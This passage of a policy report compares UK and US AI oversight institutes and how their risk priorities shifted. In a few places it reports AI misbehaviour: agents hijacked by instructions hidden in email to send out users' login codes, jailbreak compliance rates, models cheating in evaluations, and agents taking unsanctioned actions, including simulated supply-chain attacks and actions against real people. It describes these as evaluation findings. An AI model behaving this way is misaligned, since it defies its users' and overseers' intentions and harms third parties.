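Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said its scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

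The second phrase denied that the institute would rule on what bias is, which nobody had proposed. The institute's 2023 remit was to measure biased output. The press release, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was clearer. In it, DSIT announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

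Both statements can be roughly true if the institute was already doing little on bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus. This also suggests that he thought the new name described existing work.

The institute did gain the criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and begin collaborating with the defence laboratory on dual-use science. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said that ministers would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute later published some findings on Chinese models anyway.

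Loss of control remained on the AI Security Institute's agenda after "security" entered its name. In the speech announcing the new name, Kyle warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A month later, the institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in its safeguards, control and alignment teams. By February 2026, the institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had chosen its first 60 projects and raised its total funding to £27m. The House of Lords Library found that both the current and previous governments had acknowledged the risk of losing control and supported work to reduce it.

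The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. Kyle had described the partnership's purpose more narrowly, as assessing what AI can do in dual-use science. His account doesn't rule out the broader turn, but the partnership alone is weak evidence for it.

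A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" attention to bias. He also worried that they no longer had a plan for harms they had once promised to tackle through the institute. The second objection is stronger, because the 2023 remit gave people outside government grounds to ask for more work on bias, even if the institute had published little. After February 2025, ministers could reply that bias was another body's responsibility.

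The parent body can't explain the change, because the institute belonged to DSIT before and after it. DSIT was also responsible for online safety, including harmful and illegal content, so the mission hypothesis would if anything predict more work on content. Political direction better explains the formal exclusion of bias, but not why the institute had published so little on bias before any minister excluded it. The interests of the staff may have mattered, as may the difficulty of measuring the effects of bias in a laboratory.

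### A count of the 2026 posts

The research agenda sets out what the institute intends to do, so its blog is a useful check on the agenda. The blog lists 41 posts from January to October 2026, the first on 2 February. Fifteen are undated but appear between dated posts.

The count below is this report's own, and no second coder has checked it. A post whose title names a risk is counted under that risk, even if it announces a grant or a partnership. If the title is unclear, the classification follows the institute's one-line summary. The summary of "How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?", for example, shows that the post is about models that act against their users' intentions. All other posts are counted under methods and organisation, including two on how people use AI, which fit none of the four classes.

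| Class | Posts | Share of the 26 about a risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | 0 | 0% | None |
| Misuse | 13 | 50% | "An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime" |
| Misalignment | 11 | 42% | "Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?" |
| Consumer harm | 2 | 8% | "Ask Don't Tell: Reducing Sycophancy in Large Language Models" |
| Methods and organisation | 15 | Not counted | "Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook" |

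Eight of the misuse posts are about cyberattacks or defences against them, and two are about biological models. The other three cover fraud, synthetic voices and jailbreaking.

Several titles could go in more than one class. "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" describes a cyberattack, which suggests misuse, but "unsanctioned" means the model exceeded its instructions, so it counts as misalignment here. "Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations" also counts as misalignment because the models broke their testers' rules, but it could equally be classed as a post about methods, since cheating makes test results unreliable.

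If both posts moved, misuse would lead by 14 to 9. But a stricter coder could remove three posts from misuse: those on cyber defence, the voice security partnership and how large a budget cyber tests need. That change alone would put misalignment ahead by 11 to 10. The count therefore doesn't show which of the two comes first. The gap between these two and the other two classes is much more reliable.

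### How the posts compare with the agenda

The posts can also be sorted by the agenda's domains. The institute doesn't present the order of its list as a ranking, so publishing more posts on a domain lower in the list doesn't mean that it abandoned its plan.

| Domain, in the agenda's order | Posts in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 8 |
| Dual-use science | 2 |
| Criminal misuse | 2 |
| Autonomous systems, with control and alignment | 11 |
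| Societal resilience | 2 |
| Human influence | 2 |

Cyber misuse is prominent in both the agenda and the posts. Autonomous systems is fourth in the agenda but has the most posts, partly because the control and alignment teams' posts count towards its total. The low figure for dual-use science is due to secrecy at least as much as to low priority.

Events also added to the number of misalignment posts. Of the five published since the start of July, four report what models did in the institute's tests and simulations, including an incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Although the institute could plan in May 2025 to study such behaviour, it could not have planned for that incident. This supports the view that the emphasis on misalignment is due to new model capabilities, since the institute would have had much less to report if the models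 had behaved as intended.

Both posts on consumer harm come from the human influence team. One found that the way a user phrases a question affects *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The other introduced RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask, in text and speech across five languages.

This team has been more active than its 2026 work alone suggests. In December 2025 the journal Science published the team's large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and that September the team posted about a study of people who use chatbots for political information. The post's title, "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?", is the closest the institute has come to content control since its change of name. The researchers evidently felt free to study false political information, even though ministers had excluded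 freedom of speech from the institute's work.

Crime also appears less prominent in the count than in the agenda. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* described plans to test audio, images and video as well as text, to examine consumer apps built on AI models, and to look for signs of crime in anonymised records of how people use AI. The main result on the institute's blog in 2026 is a method for measuring how much text-based models help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The broader tests may be unfinished or unpublished.

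### A new parent body and no new agenda

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy. Powers over online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, so the institute is no longer in the same department as the officials who deal with harmful content.

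It is too early to tell whether the institute's move to the Cabinet Office supports the mission hypothesis, though a change of parent department looks like the test the hypothesis needs. The institute published twelve posts between 23 July, the day after the government announced the move, and the end of October. Three are about misuse, four about misalignment and five about methods and organisation, and two of the four on misalignment concern the same incident. The Cabinet Office's job of supporting the prime minister and coordinating other departments is also too broad for the hypothesis to predict an emphasis on any one risk.

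In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still linked to its May 2025 research agenda as the most recent one, and no newer agenda or strategy had appeared by the end of November. The best evidence of its current concerns is its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain.

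The letter covers only one danger, so it is a poor guide to the balance of the whole programme, but it does show the overseer influencing the politicians above it. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he made human control of AI the core principle of the agreement he wants from the G20. The mission hypothesis assumes that priorities pass down from the parent body, but here the overseer seems to have shaped its parent body's priorities as well.

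The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that calls for regulation were growing louder, and the standards would bring the institute closer to setting expectations for companies. The government's latest funding is less clearly aimed at control. The Budget added £500m for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not specify how much would go to each.

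## The United States: the Commerce Department's institute from 2023 to May 2026

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to continue work begun under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Under President Trump, the institute got a new name and new instructions but stayed within NIST, part of the Commerce Department.

### Twelve risks in the generative AI profile

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to write a companion on generative AI to NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The voluntary companion, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is subtitled "Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile"; a profile applies the general framework to one technology. NIST listed twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, sorted here by the same rules as TC260's first framework.

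| Risk | NIST's definition, shortened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Easier access to weapons knowledge or design | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False answers that the model gives confidently | Content control |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | Content control |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data | Consumer harm |
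| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing power | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination; worse performance for some groups | Consumer harm |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance; emotional entanglement | Consumer harm |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation campaigns | Content control |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks; attacks on AI systems | Misuse |
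| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work; exposed trade secrets | None |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material; intimate images made without consent | Content control |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted parts from suppliers | None |

Content control accounts for four of the nine risks in NIST's list that fit a class, a larger share than in TC260's framework (four of fifteen). No second coder has checked either count. If abusive images count as misuse, content control, misuse and consumer harm tie at three each, and the American share is still slightly higher. This fits poorly with the mission hypothesis, which would predict a larger share for the Chinese committee, steered by an internet regulator, than for NIST, a measurement agency. However, NIST's concerns were hatred, abuse and falsehood, and nothing in its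 list resembles TC260's concern with threats to the state's ideology.

Misalignment is missing because NIST covered only risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It applied the same standard to weapons. It cited research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack, though the models tested are now several generations old.

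The profile's advice doesn't give the twelve risks equal weight. Most of the suggested actions address four topics that a public working group had concentrated on: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents and content provenance (records of where a picture, recording or text came from). Provenance is mainly a defence against fake images and disinformation, so synthetic content got more practical attention than the risk list implies.

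### The draft guidance on misuse

The profile came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The institute wrote narrower guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which was in its second draft by January 2025. It covers deliberate misuse, but not accidents, involving large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

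The institute set developers seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of each planned release.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse afterwards and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company does all this.

The fourth step measures *marginal risk*, the additional danger a model creates. If a would-be poisoner can find the same recipe in a library, a model that recites it adds little danger. The institute also warned that an attacker who gets a dangerous answer may still need materials, equipment and skill.

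According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft took account of comments from more than 70 experts and added long appendices on two "high-priority" areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse. The institute also included sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults among its examples of misuse. Six months earlier, NIST's laboratory, another unit of the same agency, had classified such images as a type of content rather than as a type of misuse.

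Misalignment appears in the draft only in a footnote. Biden's order had defined the models in question partly by dangerous abilities, including evading human control through deception. The institute quoted this definition, but its seven objectives are about malicious people.

### The renaming and the AI Action Plan

When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, it kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks and took on tasks that had little to do with risk. NIST lists the centre's current duties as including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

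In July, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. These subjects correspond closely to three of the profile's twelve risks: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. The instruction named the general framework, so on a strict reading NIST could have left the profile alone. If NIST had also removed those three risks from the profile, the remaining list would have had three content risks, two misuse risks and two consumer harms.

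According to NIST, the plan also required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and whether foreign systems brought security weaknesses or malign influence.

The White House told NIST to stop writing about misinformation in general and had CAISI look for foreign influence. Both subjects fall under content control, so the plan changed whose falsehoods the government worried about more than it changed the class of risk.

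US agencies had begun testing Chinese models for party messaging before the plan. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on 10 July, about two weeks earlier. According to the memo, the State and Commerce departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line. It isn't clear whether CAISI used the same questions. In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) had called DeepSeek a "profound threat", citing data sent to China and covert censorship.

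### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

| Subject | Main finding | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark | None |
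| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance | None |
| Agent hijacking | Agents on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | Misuse |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, US models with 8% | Misuse |
| Party narratives | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many as US models | Content control |
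| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | None |

The performance gap varied widely by subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%, according to figures CAISI later reprinted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. The gap would have mattered little to a company that wanted a model to answer general questions, but more to one that wanted an agent to repair software.

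In the hijacking tests, CAISI gave an agent an ordinary job and hid a hostile instruction in material it had to read. For instance, an assistant sorting someone's email might open a message containing an instruction to send the user's login codes to a stranger. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that R1 tried to send out such codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that, in another set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none.

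This work predates the Action Plan. In early 2026 NIST called hijacking a key area for CAISI and referred to a post on improving hijacking tests from about a year earlier, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute.

### How CAISI measured party narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. NIST defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set. If each question counts equally, the calculation is

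$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $m_i$ is the number of talking points attached to question $i$, and $c_i$ is the number that the answer repeats.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three questions. The first, about Taiwan, has four talking points, and the answer repeats one of them (25%). The second has five, and the answer repeats none (0%). The third has two, and the answer repeats one (50%). The score is the average of the three percentages, 25%.

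Ticong reported that, on the 2025 questions, V3.1 aligned with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The "four times" in CAISI's summary is close to the difference in Chinese, but in English V3.1's rate was about double that of the American models. Both of V3.1's rates are low in absolute terms.

CAISI uses the score to measure censorship, but repeating propaganda and withholding information are different behaviours. A model that refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings would repeat no talking points, so it would seem to score zero under the published definition. The score also depends on who decides which claims are party narratives and which of those are misleading. These are political judgements, which CAISI didn't have to make when checking whether an agent had sent a phishing email.

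Another approach measures how far a model's answers differ from those of other models, which avoids having to decide what is true. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that R1 diverged from the comparison models in all ten categories. This supports CAISI's general finding, though most of the comparison models were Western. However, a version of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud did not diverge. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, and Ticong took CAISI's results to mean that the censorship is built into the model. The Amazon result suggests that what users see also depends on who hosts the model and how.

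CAISI's questions may also have been too narrow. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports an experiment with questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. A test limited to questions about China would miss these answers.

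### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published a much shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. It found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Kimi aligned with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since its September report, and warned that these scores are not comparable with the 12% and 5% it reported then for V3.1. On the new set, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

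Who is at risk depends partly on language. An American company using Kimi in English would have met little party messaging, but Chinese-speaking users would have met much more. Few people were using the model. A month after its release, its downloads from Hugging Face were only 10% of R1's at the same stage.

The next report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, came out on 1 May 2026 and was almost entirely about capability. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models two months old.

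To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times better. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

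The cost finding had reversed since September. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more across the seven.

| Reported results | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hijacking or jailbreaking | Yes | No | No |
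| Party narratives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No |

CAISI may have tested V4 Pro for censorship without publishing the results. Its next assessment, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), has sections on hijacking and safeguards but still none on party narratives.

### Risk assessment and trade competition

The DeepSeek evaluation can look like marketing for American products. Three of its six main findings concern performance, cost and adoption, none of which is a danger in itself, and Lutnick used the release to warn against relying on foreign AI. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for banning DeepSeek on government devices.

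The choice of comparisons could also have favoured the American side. The cost finding compared V3.1 with one smaller American model, and Daily Security Review notes that CAISI acknowledged the limits of this. The security tests raise a harder problem. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but this can only be true of the open models, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI said it ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reached closed American models through cloud services. It added that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. If CAISI did the same in 2025, it tested DeepSeek's models without any filters the company might add and compared them with commercial services that may have had filters.

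There is still a good reason to test DeepSeek in that form, because anyone can download the weights and build a product on them without the developer's filters, and many people had done so. There is also a case for including adoption in a risk report. NIST's generative AI profile treats risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and severity, and a flaw in a model is more likely to hurt someone if thousands of companies use it. Capability matters for a similar reason, since a model that can't write working malware is of little use to a criminal even if it never refuses. Cost is harder to justify as a risk measure, except as a guide to future adoption.

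The later reports are the best evidence that CAISI measured honestly. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, then published a cost result that favoured the Chinese company. It also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. An office that only wanted to promote American products would probably have left these findings out. But the selection of models remained one-sided. All of these reports were about Chinese models and used American ones as the baseline, so the criticism applies more to what CAISI chose to test than to its methods.

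### A constant parent and changing priorities

The institute stayed within the Commerce Department throughout, so the department's mission can't by itself explain why bias, climate and misinformation lost priority or why Chinese Communist Party narratives became a subject for testing. Presidential direction fits the timing better. NIST wrote the profile because Biden's order required it, and the institute's misuse guidance cites the same order and a national security memorandum from October 2024. CAISI presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to Trump's plan. In each case, the White House had largely set the subject before the overseer began writing.

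The institute's priorities changed less than a comparison of the profile with the DeepSeek evaluation suggests, because a different part of NIST wrote the profile and a general list of risks will always cover more than a test report. The institute's own guidance of January 2025 was already entirely about misuse. Eight months later, two of the three risk findings in the DeepSeek evaluation were about misuse, and the third, on Party narratives, was new. Consumer harm was not a main subject of either document.

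NIST's mission helps to explain what stayed the same. A measurement agency can be expected to prefer dangers it can measure, and NIST excluded speculative risks from the profile in 2024, a year before CAISI was instructed to focus on "demonstrable" ones. This preference lasted through a change of government, and because of it NIST gave misalignment little attention, at least until there were incidents it could measure.

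Competitiveness is also part of Commerce's mission. A department responsible for economic growth has an interest in whether American AI is better, cheaper and more widely used than Chinese AI, and the findings on performance, cost and adoption fit that interest. Even the announcement of the misuse draft, first released five days before Trump took office, ends with the goal of advancing American leadership in AI, although NIST edited the page in February and may have added the phrase then. However, the department had the same mission in 2024, when its agency was writing about bias and the environment. The mission made trade comparisons a natural task for CAISI, but only the new administration assigned them.

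These comparisons are also weak support for the mission hypothesis, which is about the risks an overseer stresses. Losing market share to a Chinese company is a risk to American business, but it belongs to none of the four classes. The narrative test belongs to one, but Commerce's mission does not predict it. Political direction explains why CAISI began that test, but not why the V4 Pro report omits the results, since the president and his plan had not changed between December 2025 and May 2026. Limited staff, a narrower brief or a decision not to publish could each explain the omission.

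## The United States: frontier model assessment passes to security agencies in 2026

On 2 June 2026, a month after CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order put the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, in charge of deciding which AI models are capable enough at cyberattacks to need early review. NIST, CAISI's parent body, got only an advisory role.

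### Executive Order 14409

Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending computer systems. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen the defences of federal networks. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

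Section 3 covers new models. It gave the treasury secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets it.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
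4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence. The 30 days end earlier than some press accounts suggest. If a company plans to give a model to power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September.

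The three agencies must consult several officials about the design, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. NIST is not among those the NSA director is to consult when deciding whether a particular model is covered. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

Section 3 directs the agencies to measure only one risk, cyber capability. It leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which were part of CAISI's remit, as well as loss of control, propaganda, discrimination and privacy. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. The briefing also covers a presidential memorandum of 5 June under which AI systems adopted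 for national security must be "steerable, and controllable". This requirement is close to a concern with misalignment, but it applies to the government's own tools, not to models that companies release to the public.

The institute's misuse guidance of January 2025 treated chemical and biological misuse as a high priority, but section 3 omits it. The four classes of risk are too broad to show this change. The guidance and section 3 both deal almost entirely with misuse, so the distance between them is close to zero.

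Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Keeping some cyber tests secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. Liu's proposal allows for this because the research centres already have secure facilities.

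### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

In June the Wall Street Journal, citing "people familiar with the matter", reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Hindustan Times also ran the article, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her quoted statement did not address the halt.

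The Journal's sources said some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others in the administration were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed details of those testing agreements from its website in May, before Trump signed the order.

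CAISI continued to test models for the government, according to both outlets. In July, NIST published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the latest model from Moonshot AI. Officials may have relaxed the halt or made an exception for Chinese models, which CAISI was supposed to evaluate publicly under the AI Action Plan. The halt evidently had some effect, because Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

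### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It covers only cyber capabilities and relies on two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, in stages that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

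The second test is an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

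The testers disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. This avoids a problem with the DeepSeek evaluation, in which refusals by American models may have affected the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The testers gave a practical reason for at least part of the cyber-only scope, so it may not be an early effect of the order. They ran only a selective set of cyber evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. That explains the small number of cyber tests better than the absence of other tests. They also had only a week between the model's release and the report, and the work had to suit two institutes with different remits.

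CAISI's other reports don't show a steady narrowing either. CAISI left hijacking tests out of its V4 Pro report before the order, then included them again in its GLM-5.2 report afterwards.

### A test of the mission hypothesis

The order is a better test of the mission hypothesis than most of the earlier changes, because it gave the lead to an agency with a very different mission.

| | CAISI's work before the order | Under the order |
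|---|---|---|
| Lead | NIST, a measurement and standards agency | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA director designating models |
| Risks named | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Publication | Reports on selected models | Classified benchmarks |

The order concentrates on cyberattacks and provides for little publication, as can be expected when the lead agency is an intelligence agency that also defends networks. But Trump chose the risk and the lead agency in the same document, so the NSA's new role cannot have caused the narrower list of risks.

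The Treasury's role fits the hypothesis less well. A finance ministry has an interest in protecting banks, but its brief doesn't make it an obvious choice to help design tests of AI models. The Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger role in model evaluation. His influence may explain the Treasury's role better than the department's mission does.

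New model capabilities are another explanation for the focus on cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* links the review of new models to concern that they can find long-overlooked flaws in important software. The Journal described the restrictions on CAISI as part of the White House's response to models such as Mythos.

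Britain's experience supports this explanation. AISI was part of DSIT until July, and it too concentrated on cyberattacks more than on any other kind of misuse, so an overseer could focus on cyberattacks without getting a new parent body.

But AISI also published work on biological models and misalignment, while Trump's order covered only cyber capabilities. New capabilities don't explain that difference, or why American officials would tell CAISI to stop publishing while AISI kept publishing. The greater role of security agencies more plausibly explains the secrecy. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing its findings if those agencies gained more control.

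Trump had postponed an earlier draft of the order because he thought it could interfere with the American lead over China, according to CBS News. His advisers also disagreed about how strict the government should be.

Those disagreements affected decisions about particular models. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent body, had the legal power to block Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable, and formally did so. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among Bessent, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and other people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on the decision.

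### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies three days later. Three unnamed sources said the administration did not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

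The main account of its contents also comes from unnamed sources, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Various officials, not a single office, would carry out the review, which would weaken the NSA's control if the account is right.

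"National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order behind it. A reader of the order alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the government was ignoring a risk it was testing for. The change in practice may have been small. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and Transformer cited reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards.

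The framework excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3, because it depends on developers' cooperation (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment is therefore a poor guide to how the government reviews closed American models. Anyone can download and test an open model without the developer's help, but outsiders can't see the classified tests that closed models undergo before release.

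### The Super Intelligence Force and the autumn publications

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

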